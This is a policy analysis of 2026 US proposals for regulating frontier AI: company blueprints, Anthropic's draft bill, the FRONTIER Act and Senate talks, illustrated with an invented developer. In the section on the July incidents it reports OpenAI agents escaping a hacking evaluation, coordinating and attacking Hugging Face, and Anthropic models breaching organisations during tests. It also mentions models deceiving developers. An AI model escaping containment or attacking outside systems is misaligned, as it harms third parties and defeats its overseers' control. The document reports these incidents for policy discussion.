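The institute's most serious objection was that state rules would be gone years before the federal ones worked. Congress can override state laws the day it passes a statute, but CAISI would need years to develop tests, hire staff and certify assessors.

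OpenAI partly anticipated this. It proposed to add CAISI's duties in phases, and to displace state laws on frontier safety once the federal framework was "in place". But the framework could count as "in place" once enacted, long before CAISI was ready to evaluate anything. Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

OpenAI also changed its position on liability. In 2025 it wanted protection from lawsuits for developers who joined the federal partnership. Its 2026 blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", although that wording leaves room for narrower ones. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that liability is what would give the other duties consequences, and that OpenAI had stated it only as a principle.

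PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that in 2026 OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill and suggested a requirement similar to Illinois's. That position was consistent with OpenAI's plan, though not with wanting the strictest rules available. Anthropic supported the bill, and one of its officials wrote that it "raises the bar on AI safety".

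### Anthropic: several ways to block a model

In its Advanced AI Framework, published on 10 June, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if those developers either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold could cover a well-funded laboratory that builds a powerful model before it has much to sell. California's law exempts such a company from its strictest duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

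The framework covers biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of those three worse. A developer would test for all four and publish a report on its overall risks every six months. It would also certify each year that it had followed its own safety framework, and could face penalties for a material misrepresentation.

Under Anthropic's proposal, Tarn would have to hire an independent person or firm as an evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, and publish an opinion on whether Tarn had judged the danger correctly. If Tarn had rated the risk to water plants as low, the evaluator could say publicly that this was wrong.

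Anthropic was less definite about what should happen next. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments, but it put the details under "possible approaches" and not with its recommendations. In one approach, an agency could act after any of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
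- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the deployed models, even with their safeguards.

The agency could fine the company, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could let the agency impose these remedies itself or require it to seek them in court. They could also require the agency to act on one of the listed violations rather than on its own assessment of the risk.

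That last restriction would protect a developer from an official who disliked the company. It would also make the public depend heavily on the evaluator. If the evaluator had enough time and access but still underestimated what Tarn's model could do, an agency would have no grounds to act, even if its own experts recognized the mistake.

Commentators compared Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, but the written framework is looser. A developer wouldn't have to wait for anyone's clearance before each release, and the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". In 2023, Dario Amodei asked the Senate for tests that a model must pass before release. Under the 2026 framework, a company's next model could be blocked or its current one withdrawn, but a dangerous model might reach users first.

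Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Congress should displace state rules only for the specific functions it took over. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company called for "surgical" preemption, and described this as a direct criticism of the White House's approach.

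The condition has a weakness because it compares federal law with Anthropic's framework rather than with the state laws that federal law would replace. The framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A federal law could therefore satisfy the condition and still give companies five times as long to report as those two states do.

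### Google: are the audits compulsory?

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), a private regulator that the industry would pay for and a federal agency would supervise. The FARO was modelled mainly on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, and on the body that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. Both write binding rules, which a federal agency can overrule.

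A private body could pay market salaries, which would help with the shortage of expertise that Senator Blumenthal worried about in 2023. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member of the body. Google considers compute a poor measure of risk. It would start with a threshold of 10^26 operations but later replace it with a test of a model's abilities in hacking and weapons development.

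Google's paper is inconsistent about whether audits would be mandatory. One passage says the FARO would ensure that companies were "engaging with annual governance process audits", which sounds like an obligation, but the detailed proposal says laboratories "could" hire independent auditors to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. In Google's summary of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, wrote that the FARO would verify "independent, voluntary audits". The audits were therefore probably meant to be optional.

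The first audits would be voluntary. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, companies "could be required" to have their models audited against those standards. Google set no date for this requirement and did not commit to supporting it.

The audits would also reveal less than those in Illinois. Auditors would work from standard sets of documents, the company could propose fixes before the auditor finished the report, and the result would go to the FARO but not to the public. Letting a company correct problems is sensible, but if the final report left out those it had promised to fix, the FARO might never learn how often the company broke its own rules.

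Before releasing a materially new model, Tarn would have to attest that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards. It would also give the government early access, because the model advances the state of the art in hacking. Google doesn't say whether the FARO could reject the attestation and keep the model off the market. Google's comparisons suggest that the FARO would have real enforcement powers, but the proposal doesn't include any over an individual release.

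Even so, the paper was a considerable change for Google. In March 2025 the company had told the White House that governments should generally not impose checkpoints on the development of models, and a body that verifies safety practices before a launch looks a lot like a checkpoint.

The FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives and weigh safety against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". Gregory Gondwe, a media scholar at the University of Alabama, argued in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026) that this wording could make any delay look like a threat to American competitiveness. Gondwe wanted a majority of the board to represent the public, limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies, and published summaries of audit findings.

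He also objected to Google's hope that other countries would automatically accept models the FARO had verified. Automatic acceptance could save money for governments with few AI specialists. But a regulator focused on American national security might never test how well a model's safeguards work in Swahili or Bengali, and those governments would have had little say in the regulator's standards.

### Hassabis's plan for a test that models must pass

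Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal plan in July that went further than his employer's. He too wanted a body modelled on FINRA, funded by industry and supervised by the federal government, but he wanted independent members to hold most of the board's seats. He hoped the body could start work before the end of the year.

Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the law could make them compulsory, and a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This requirement is close to what Sam Altman asked the Senate for in 2023, except that a private body would do the testing.

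Like Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the plan would try out the tests before any launch depended on the results. But it leaves open who would decide when the tests are ready. Developers on the board might delay that decision for years by finding reasons to keep improving the tests.

Hassabis wanted the rules to cover every frontier model, including foreign models and those published for download. Enforcement would be hardest for the published models, because the body could stop an American cloud company from offering an untested foreign model but could do little about copies people had already downloaded. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous abilities could exist in open models beyond any government's control.

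He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. He called the June restrictions "a bit of a wake-up call" and described the administration's response to his plan as very positive. He said the heads of the other major laboratories broadly agreed with him, though Axios didn't report that any of them had endorsed the details.

| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Google, June | Hassabis, July |
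|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large developers and the most capable models; no figures | Above 10^25 operations, with $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Frontier developers, at first above 10^26 operations | All frontier models, open or closed, from any country |
| Who evaluates | CAISI, plus private assessors it certifies | An independent evaluator, perhaps later the government | Private auditors, under an industry-funded body | An industry-funded standards body |
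| What the audit or review examines | Compliance with federal duties and the company's framework | Whether the company has judged its risks correctly | Compliance with the company's framework; later, perhaps, common standards | What the model can do, through tests |
| Can anyone stop a release? | No | Yes, after a violation, in several possible ways | No such power stated | Not at first; later a model must pass |
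| State laws | Displaced where they cover the same frontier risks | Displaced narrowly, and only by a strong federal law | Federal government leads; no explicit displacement | No position reported |
| Liability | No blanket protection | Compliance gives no immunity or presumption | Not addressed for frontier models | No position reported |

The positions of Meta, Microsoft and xAI are less clear. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as examples of developers with a published blueprint for federal legislation. It didn't name the other three, but that doesn't prove they had no proposals. Microsoft published a licensing plan in 2023 but argued against preapproval in 2025. In October 2026 the journalist Teddy Schleifer reported that Meta had withdrawn $25 million of the $65 million it had committed to political campaigns.

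### Who decides how safe is safe enough

ARI also published its own plan in 2026, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which is a useful benchmark for the companies' proposals. It would require checks on whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. The adequacy check would mean little if developers defined "adequate" themselves. ARI would have the government define it by setting minimum standards, and the government could never lower the level of protection from one review to the next.

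None of the three companies proposed exactly this. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop standards and evaluate models, but the developer would still decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Under Anthropic's, an outside evaluator would give an opinion on that question but would have no federal minimum standard to apply. Google's FARO would eventually write common standards, with industry representatives on its board.

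Under ARI's plan, federal examiners would do all the checking at first. Private verifiers could take over part of it once the government certified that there were enough qualified ones, but officials would always judge whether a framework was adequate. Fees would pass through a public fund. Each developer would have two verifiers in every area of risk, and the government would eventually assign one of them.

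Staffing would be difficult. ARI conceded that the government probably couldn't examine every developer continuously as the field grew, so it planned for private help. At the present scale, though, its approach is fairly practical. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier laboratories and suggested that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private profession built from scratch.

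ARI would also let senior officials halt a dangerous activity immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and would stay in force for a fixed period while the court considered the request. The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Tarn would have to stop its launch before arguing against the order, so a mistaken order would delay the launch by at least three days. But letting the launch continue during the argument might allow someone to attack a water plant.

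ARI's proposal is the clearest of the four on state law. Compliance with a federal duty would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would still apply under a federal deadline of 15 days. The developers would file fewer duplicate reports, but they would still have to meet the strictest state's requirements.

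### Anthropic's draft bill

By September 2026 Anthropic had turned its framework into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy and reported on it on 16 October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarizes Politico's account in full, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed the bill represented its June proposals.

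The draft kept much of the framework. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports, protect whistleblowers, and submit to regular outside evaluation. But the draft was narrower than the June text on blocking a model and on state law.

| | June framework | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards, or missing or inadequate evaluations | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
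| Sources of risk | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control |
| Who can order it | An agency, either directly or through a court | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who vets evaluators | Possible licensing, ratings and random assignment | Registration with the Commerce Department |
| State laws | Displaced only by a federal law as strong as the framework | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

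The harm threshold attracted the most attention. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) complained that the government could not act against a model that might kill only a few people, or one that enabled fraud. Anthropic correctly answered that the numbers came from California law. The June framework had already recommended SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But California uses that definition to set which risks developers must plan for, while the draft used it to limit when the government could act. A high threshold does less damage in a planning rule, because a company that prepares for a disaster on that scale will often prevent smaller ones too.

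The word "imminent" may have mattered more than the numbers. The June framework treated an imminent risk as a reason to move faster, for example by imposing a temporary remedy before a court had ruled. The draft allowed a model to be blocked only if the risk was imminent. Suppose tests show that Tarn's model can disable water plants, but nobody knows of a planned attack. Tarn's lawyers would argue that the danger was serious but not imminent, and a judge might agree.

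The timetable could also let a model launch before the Commerce Department learns of an imminent risk, because evaluators would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report one. If they finished on a Monday and Tarn launched on the Wednesday, they could report on the Thursday and still meet the deadline. The department would only then begin preparing its case.

The framework had already listed going to court as an option. Anthropic also had reasons to want a judge involved. In February the administration banned the company from the Pentagon and designated it a "supply chain risk", and in March Anthropic won a preliminary ruling against the designation. The overnight order followed in June. A company with that history would naturally worry about an official who can shut down its products without giving evidence to anyone.

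Critics accepted that officials might abuse such a power, but thought Anthropic had overcorrected. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, wrote that the agency's head would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would then have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer. Calvin also read the draft as preventing states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspended a model. He concluded that the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than existing law did.

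Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. This argument is strong if the draft did remove state courts' power to act, because a state judge can already order a defendant to stop doing something dangerous. How far the draft would have restricted the federal government is less certain. According to the press accounts, no other federal agency could suspend a model, but Anthropic maintained that the bill did not replace export controls or other national security powers. If Anthropic was right, the government could still have repeated its June order.

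Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more favourable, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and praising its provisions on auditors' continuing employment and access to information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House, on emergency powers and officials' authority to write rules. He also thought it remarkable that the draft didn't require licences for evaluators. Companies could pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, so evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome review. Anthropic had warned about this in its framework, calling it "evaluator shopping".

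Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, criticized Anthropic's draft for failing to meet the company's own condition. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress shouldn't override state laws without a federal law as strong as the framework. The draft was weaker than the framework but still overrode some state laws. This is the hardest criticism for Anthropic to answer, because it doesn't depend on any judgement about how dangerous AI is or how far to trust the government.

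Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and that some members of Congress would support a law only if it limited regulation. This is a normal way to negotiate, but thezvi warned that legislators might treat an opening offer from the company best known for safety as the most anyone could reasonably ask.

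Cimino also pointed to ways the draft was stronger than his critics allowed. A court could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it, which thezvi conceded was a big improvement. Developers would have to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems, which would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, although such an attack probably wouldn't meet the threshold for blocking the model. The draft also preserved injured people's claims under state common law.

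He accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be "so high that the power never gets used", and said it was probably time to re-evaluate the harm threshold. He also promised to narrow the language on state law. Stanciuc (2026) reported the planned revision on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Two weeks later, the law firm Baker Botts still described the original terms in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and advised businesses to treat them as an early draft.

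### Amodei asks for more in November

On 30 November Amodei published a proposal that was much stricter than the draft bill. The Greek technology publication InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarised its five rules:

- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.
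- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
- After training a more capable model, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.
- The government could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Two of these rules addressed the October critics' objections. Licensing would let the government exclude evaluators who competed by being lenient. Officials could block a model based on the gap between its abilities and its safeguards, so they might be able to stop Tarn's launch without predicting an attack. Much would still depend on where Congress set the limits and who decided whether a model had crossed them.

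Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, which is called floor preemption. The draft bill takes the opposite approach to disclosure, audits and incident reports. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules.

The waiting period addresses a risk that most earlier proposals didn't cover. A company could use an unreleased model to design its successor, then use the successor to design another, while outside evaluators were still studying the first. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give the evaluators time to find problems before the company used a model to design the next one. But a developer whose best model sat idle would fall behind any rival that didn't wait.

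Anthropic itself intended to try a waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wanted in law. He can defend the difference because a law would make rivals wait too. Anthropic had also postponed the initial training of its next advanced model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay.

He welcomed the voluntary accord that companies had signed at the White House in September, but argued that even one company backing out of such promises could endanger the public. By then, Democrats, who had largely resisted attempts to override state AI laws, had won majorities in both houses of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

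## Congress and the White House after the July 2026 incidents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a hacking evaluation and attacked the systems of Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. Until then legislators had mostly debated what a developer should do before releasing a model. These breaches happened during the developers' own tests, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented them.

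Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, already had a bill nearly ready, and they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In a release from Trahan's office, a supporter called that week's escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they followed it. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate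 how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them.

Under this bargain, the companies' duties and the ban on state rules would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. That gave companies a reason to support renewing their duties, because the ban would otherwise end at the same time.

Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Consumer groups and unions attacked its treatment of state law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, told MeriTalk that tying states' hands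 was "not acceptable" (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's office said the draft would displace, for example, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and another on watermarks for AI-generated content. Neither law has much to do with the catastrophic risks the draft's frontier rules addressed, so states would have given up these protections in return for rules on a different subject.

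The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill might have gone to eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved 11 of the smaller bills in July, but the frontier safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
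| Who must publish a framework and hire an auditor | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years |
| What outsiders check | Compliance with the framework, every six months | Compliance every year; for the largest developers, also whether safeguards are adequate, at least every six months |
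| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating the development of models | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, where they concern catastrophic risk |
| When preemption expires | After three years, unless renewed | No expiry date |

The narrower preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, according to another release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the sponsors had also removed the expiry date, so a future Congress would have to pass a new law to give states back their powers. A company content with weak federal rules could lobby against that law.

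### Two kinds of audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Every company that trains one must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents. If the first customers receive a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, the developer can send the model's report to the government and publish it later.

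The other duties depend on a company's size. A company that meets the test in the table is a "large" developer. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years.

The revenue test is set low enough to include heavily funded laboratories that have only begun to sell their products. But the FRONTIER Act requires a company to meet both tests, so a laboratory could spend $20 billion on a dangerous model and avoid the audits if it sold almost nothing.

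The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

Every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. This closely resembles the compliance audit in Illinois, with the same bans on shared financial interests and on payment that depends on the result. The federal auditor would have broader access, including to staff and systems, but would look only at compliance with the framework, while the Illinois auditor must also consider whether the company has misled the public about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act penalises false statements in particular documents, such as the reports on new models and the disclosure statements that large developers file with the government, but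 it has no general ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

The federal bill would make it harder for a company to publish a framework that promised very little. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. These must at least address a list of subjects, such as how the company sets risk thresholds and protects its models from theft. How strict the requirements are would depend on the official, who could specify serious tests or do little more than repeat the list.

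Very large developers would face a second check by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only within the company.

Under the act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Tarn, the invented developer whose model can attack water plants, is big enough to need an IVO. The IVO estimates that the model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that would cause $5 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 million a year, which the benefits of a popular model could easily exceed. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $500 million a year, which the benefits may not exceed.

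Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, and the people who drink the water may get little of the benefit. The definition does at least require the IVO to judge the danger itself, which a compliance auditor has no duty to do.

The IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not privately negotiate the wording first. The process then continues on a short timetable:

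- Within 14 days, the company tells the IVO what it will do about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of the original report, the company sends the government a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes a redacted version of the IVO's report.

If the IVO later learns something that overturns its findings, it has seven days to file a new report. The government can also order an extra assessment, for example after an incident.

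The act penalises a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, refuses access or misrepresents its response. It doesn't list a penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice. But the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, and the strength of the scheme could depend on those rules.

Companies would still choose and pay their own IVOs, but an IVO that was too lenient would risk losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the models the IVO verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The IVO would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry.

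Lawsuits would put much less pressure on an IVO. The act protects licensed IVOs from claims over catastrophic harm unless someone who was seriously injured, or a representative of someone killed or seriously injured, can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few small firms would risk liability for a billion-dollar disaster in return for an assessment fee. But it also means that an IVO that was merely careless could lose its licence yet would not have to pay damages for such harm.

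The adequacy reviews might also start late. A company's duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after the government licenses the first IVO with capacity to take clients, and would never begin if none qualifies. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether a competitive market was developing.

Tarn might never need an IVO. Its revenue is $2 billion a year, so three years at that rate would take it past the $5 billion revenue test. But if it had spent only $8 billion on development in that time, it would still be one category below the companies that need an IVO, and the law would not require anyone outside the company to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

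### Incident reports and penalties

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Members of the public, including the developer's employees, may also send confidential reports.

The federal bill's definition of a reportable incident includes theft of a model, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. California's narrower definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The federal bill counts loss of control even if no one is hurt, and its exemption for evaluations covers only deception that the test was designed to provoke. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack under the bill. But the bill doesn't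 define "loss of control", so a company might argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off.

Large developers would also send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, as in Illinois. This matters because a model can do damage well before its developer decides whether to release it, as the July incidents showed.

The maximum penalty for breaking the act's reporting and audit rules is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If Tarn hid an incident for 60 days after the deadline, it could owe $60 million, or 3% of its annual revenue. The Illinois law sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation but is less clear about whether each day counts as a new one. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act if they had opted in to receive the reports.

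### The power to stop a model

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover training and internal use as well as release. It could also be partial, for example allowing access only with certain safeguards.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. "Imminent" means "present or impending". Under that wording, the Secretary could argue that Tarn's model already presents a catastrophic risk, even if nobody knows of a planned attack. Tarn would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless. The IVO would have to refer such a case to the Secretary within 72 hours of reaching its own conclusion.

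The procedure has two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary look at the evidence, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue the order before giving the developer that chance. The order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten. The Commerce Department would hold the hearing itself and have to decide within 30 days.

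A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. The developer could then challenge it in a federal court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn it on limited grounds, for example if the decision was arbitrary. Until then, no court could suspend the provisional order, except over a constitutional claim.

So Tarn could lose six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the officials had the facts right. ARI's plan would give the government only 72 hours before it had to go to court, and Anthropic's October draft would require a judge's order from the start. A mistaken order under the FRONTIER Act would be expensive for a company in close competition. But if a judge has to learn how a model works before the government can act, the order might come too late to prevent an attack.

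A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and an executive who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so Tarn couldn't escape it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June the administration had used an export-control order to restrict Anthropic's models. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have demanded the evidence, a hearing and a list of what it had to fix. However, officials could still use export controls if their concern was that foreigners might get the technology, and it could be hard to prove that they had a different motive.

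Under the emergency power, a developer could still train and release a model without a licence or other approval, and the government could stop it only after finding an imminent danger. But the power would give Washington legal authority to keep a frontier model off the market on safety grounds, which no company's promise or state transparency law provides.

### What states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits, or report incidents. States also could not require, on catastrophic-risk grounds, certification or any other approval before release, so no state could adopt the kind of licensing that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

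Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalise" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws on subjects such as fraud and consumer protection. Someone injured by Tarn's model could therefore still sue the company under ordinary state law.

The federal incident-reporting rule matches the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois and is stricter than California's. For audits, the bill adds the adequacy reviews. The main problem is timing. Preemption would presumably take effect when the president signed the bill, since it gives no later date, but the duties to publish frameworks and hire auditors would begin a year afterwards. The system for receiving incident reports might not exist for the first six months.

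If the president had signed the bill in December 2026, the first federal audit deadline would have fallen in December 2027, just before Illinois's audits were due to start, so little would have been lost on audits. But California already required developers to publish and follow their frameworks, and for a year no federal rule would have replaced that requirement. One supporter, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives the group's overall verdict in its title.

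The wording could also cause disputes. States may not "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations". Trahan's office reads this as covering the three existing laws, but a state could argue that duties it had already enacted were not new.

### OpenAI backs part of the bill

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, Reuters reported. Six days later Chris Lehane told lawmakers at a round table in Washington that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

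CBS described this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. The change was smaller than that suggests, because the company had already asked Congress for annual audits in its June blueprint. But it was now backing a proposal with sponsors and a bill number, which makes it easier to hold the company to its word.

Lehane's endorsement did not extend to the whole bill. OpenAI's June blueprint shows where the two are furthest apart:

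- The blueprint gave the government no veto over releases. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary block one in an emergency.
- The blueprint would require incident reports about deployed models. The act would also cover models in testing and internal use.
- The blueprint let developers reject the government's advice. The act tells officials to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory.

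A company can therefore be comfortable with audits, particularly when it picks the auditor, and still fight in committee against the power to stop a model.

Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. He thought Congress could move quickly on both. His list doesn't include emergency orders or preemption, the two parts of the bill that most affect who has the final say.

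Anthropic's draft bill, which reached the press in October, is closer to the FRONTIER Act than criticism of it might suggest. Both use the same harm thresholds and override state law in the same three areas. They differ most on whether an official or a judge can halt a model. Charlie Bullock, who thought Anthropic's text the weaker of the two, also wrote on X that it was "more than other frontier labs have done", CNA reported. The trade associations in June supported a draft that displaced far more state law, so their support then is little evidence of how strongly their members would support the July version.

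### A duty of care in the Senate

Senators were working on their own bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that members of both parties might introduce it the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described three main elements: a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws.

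Courts normally enforce a duty of care after someone has been hurt. The senators were considering a version that would apply before then. Under it, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

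Under such a law, the Secretary could ask Tarn for its test results and evidence that its safeguards stop attacks on water plants. Tarn would have to make its case before anyone was harmed, and a power to block models would give it a strong reason to make a good one. Legislators also wouldn't have to choose specific tests that might be outdated within a year.

The drawback is that "reasonable steps" has no settled meaning for a frontier developer. Courts define such a standard over many cases and explain their decisions, whereas a Commerce Secretary might define it privately, for a few companies, in a department that also promotes American industry. An administration that favoured rapid development could accept a two-page letter as proof, while another might reject anything short of certainty. The duty would be much stronger if Congress also required published decisions and minimum standards.

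On 16 September, advocacy groups tried to influence the talks with a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026). Signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They made three minimum demands: the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards; independent audits should be compulsory; and states should be free to go further than federal law.

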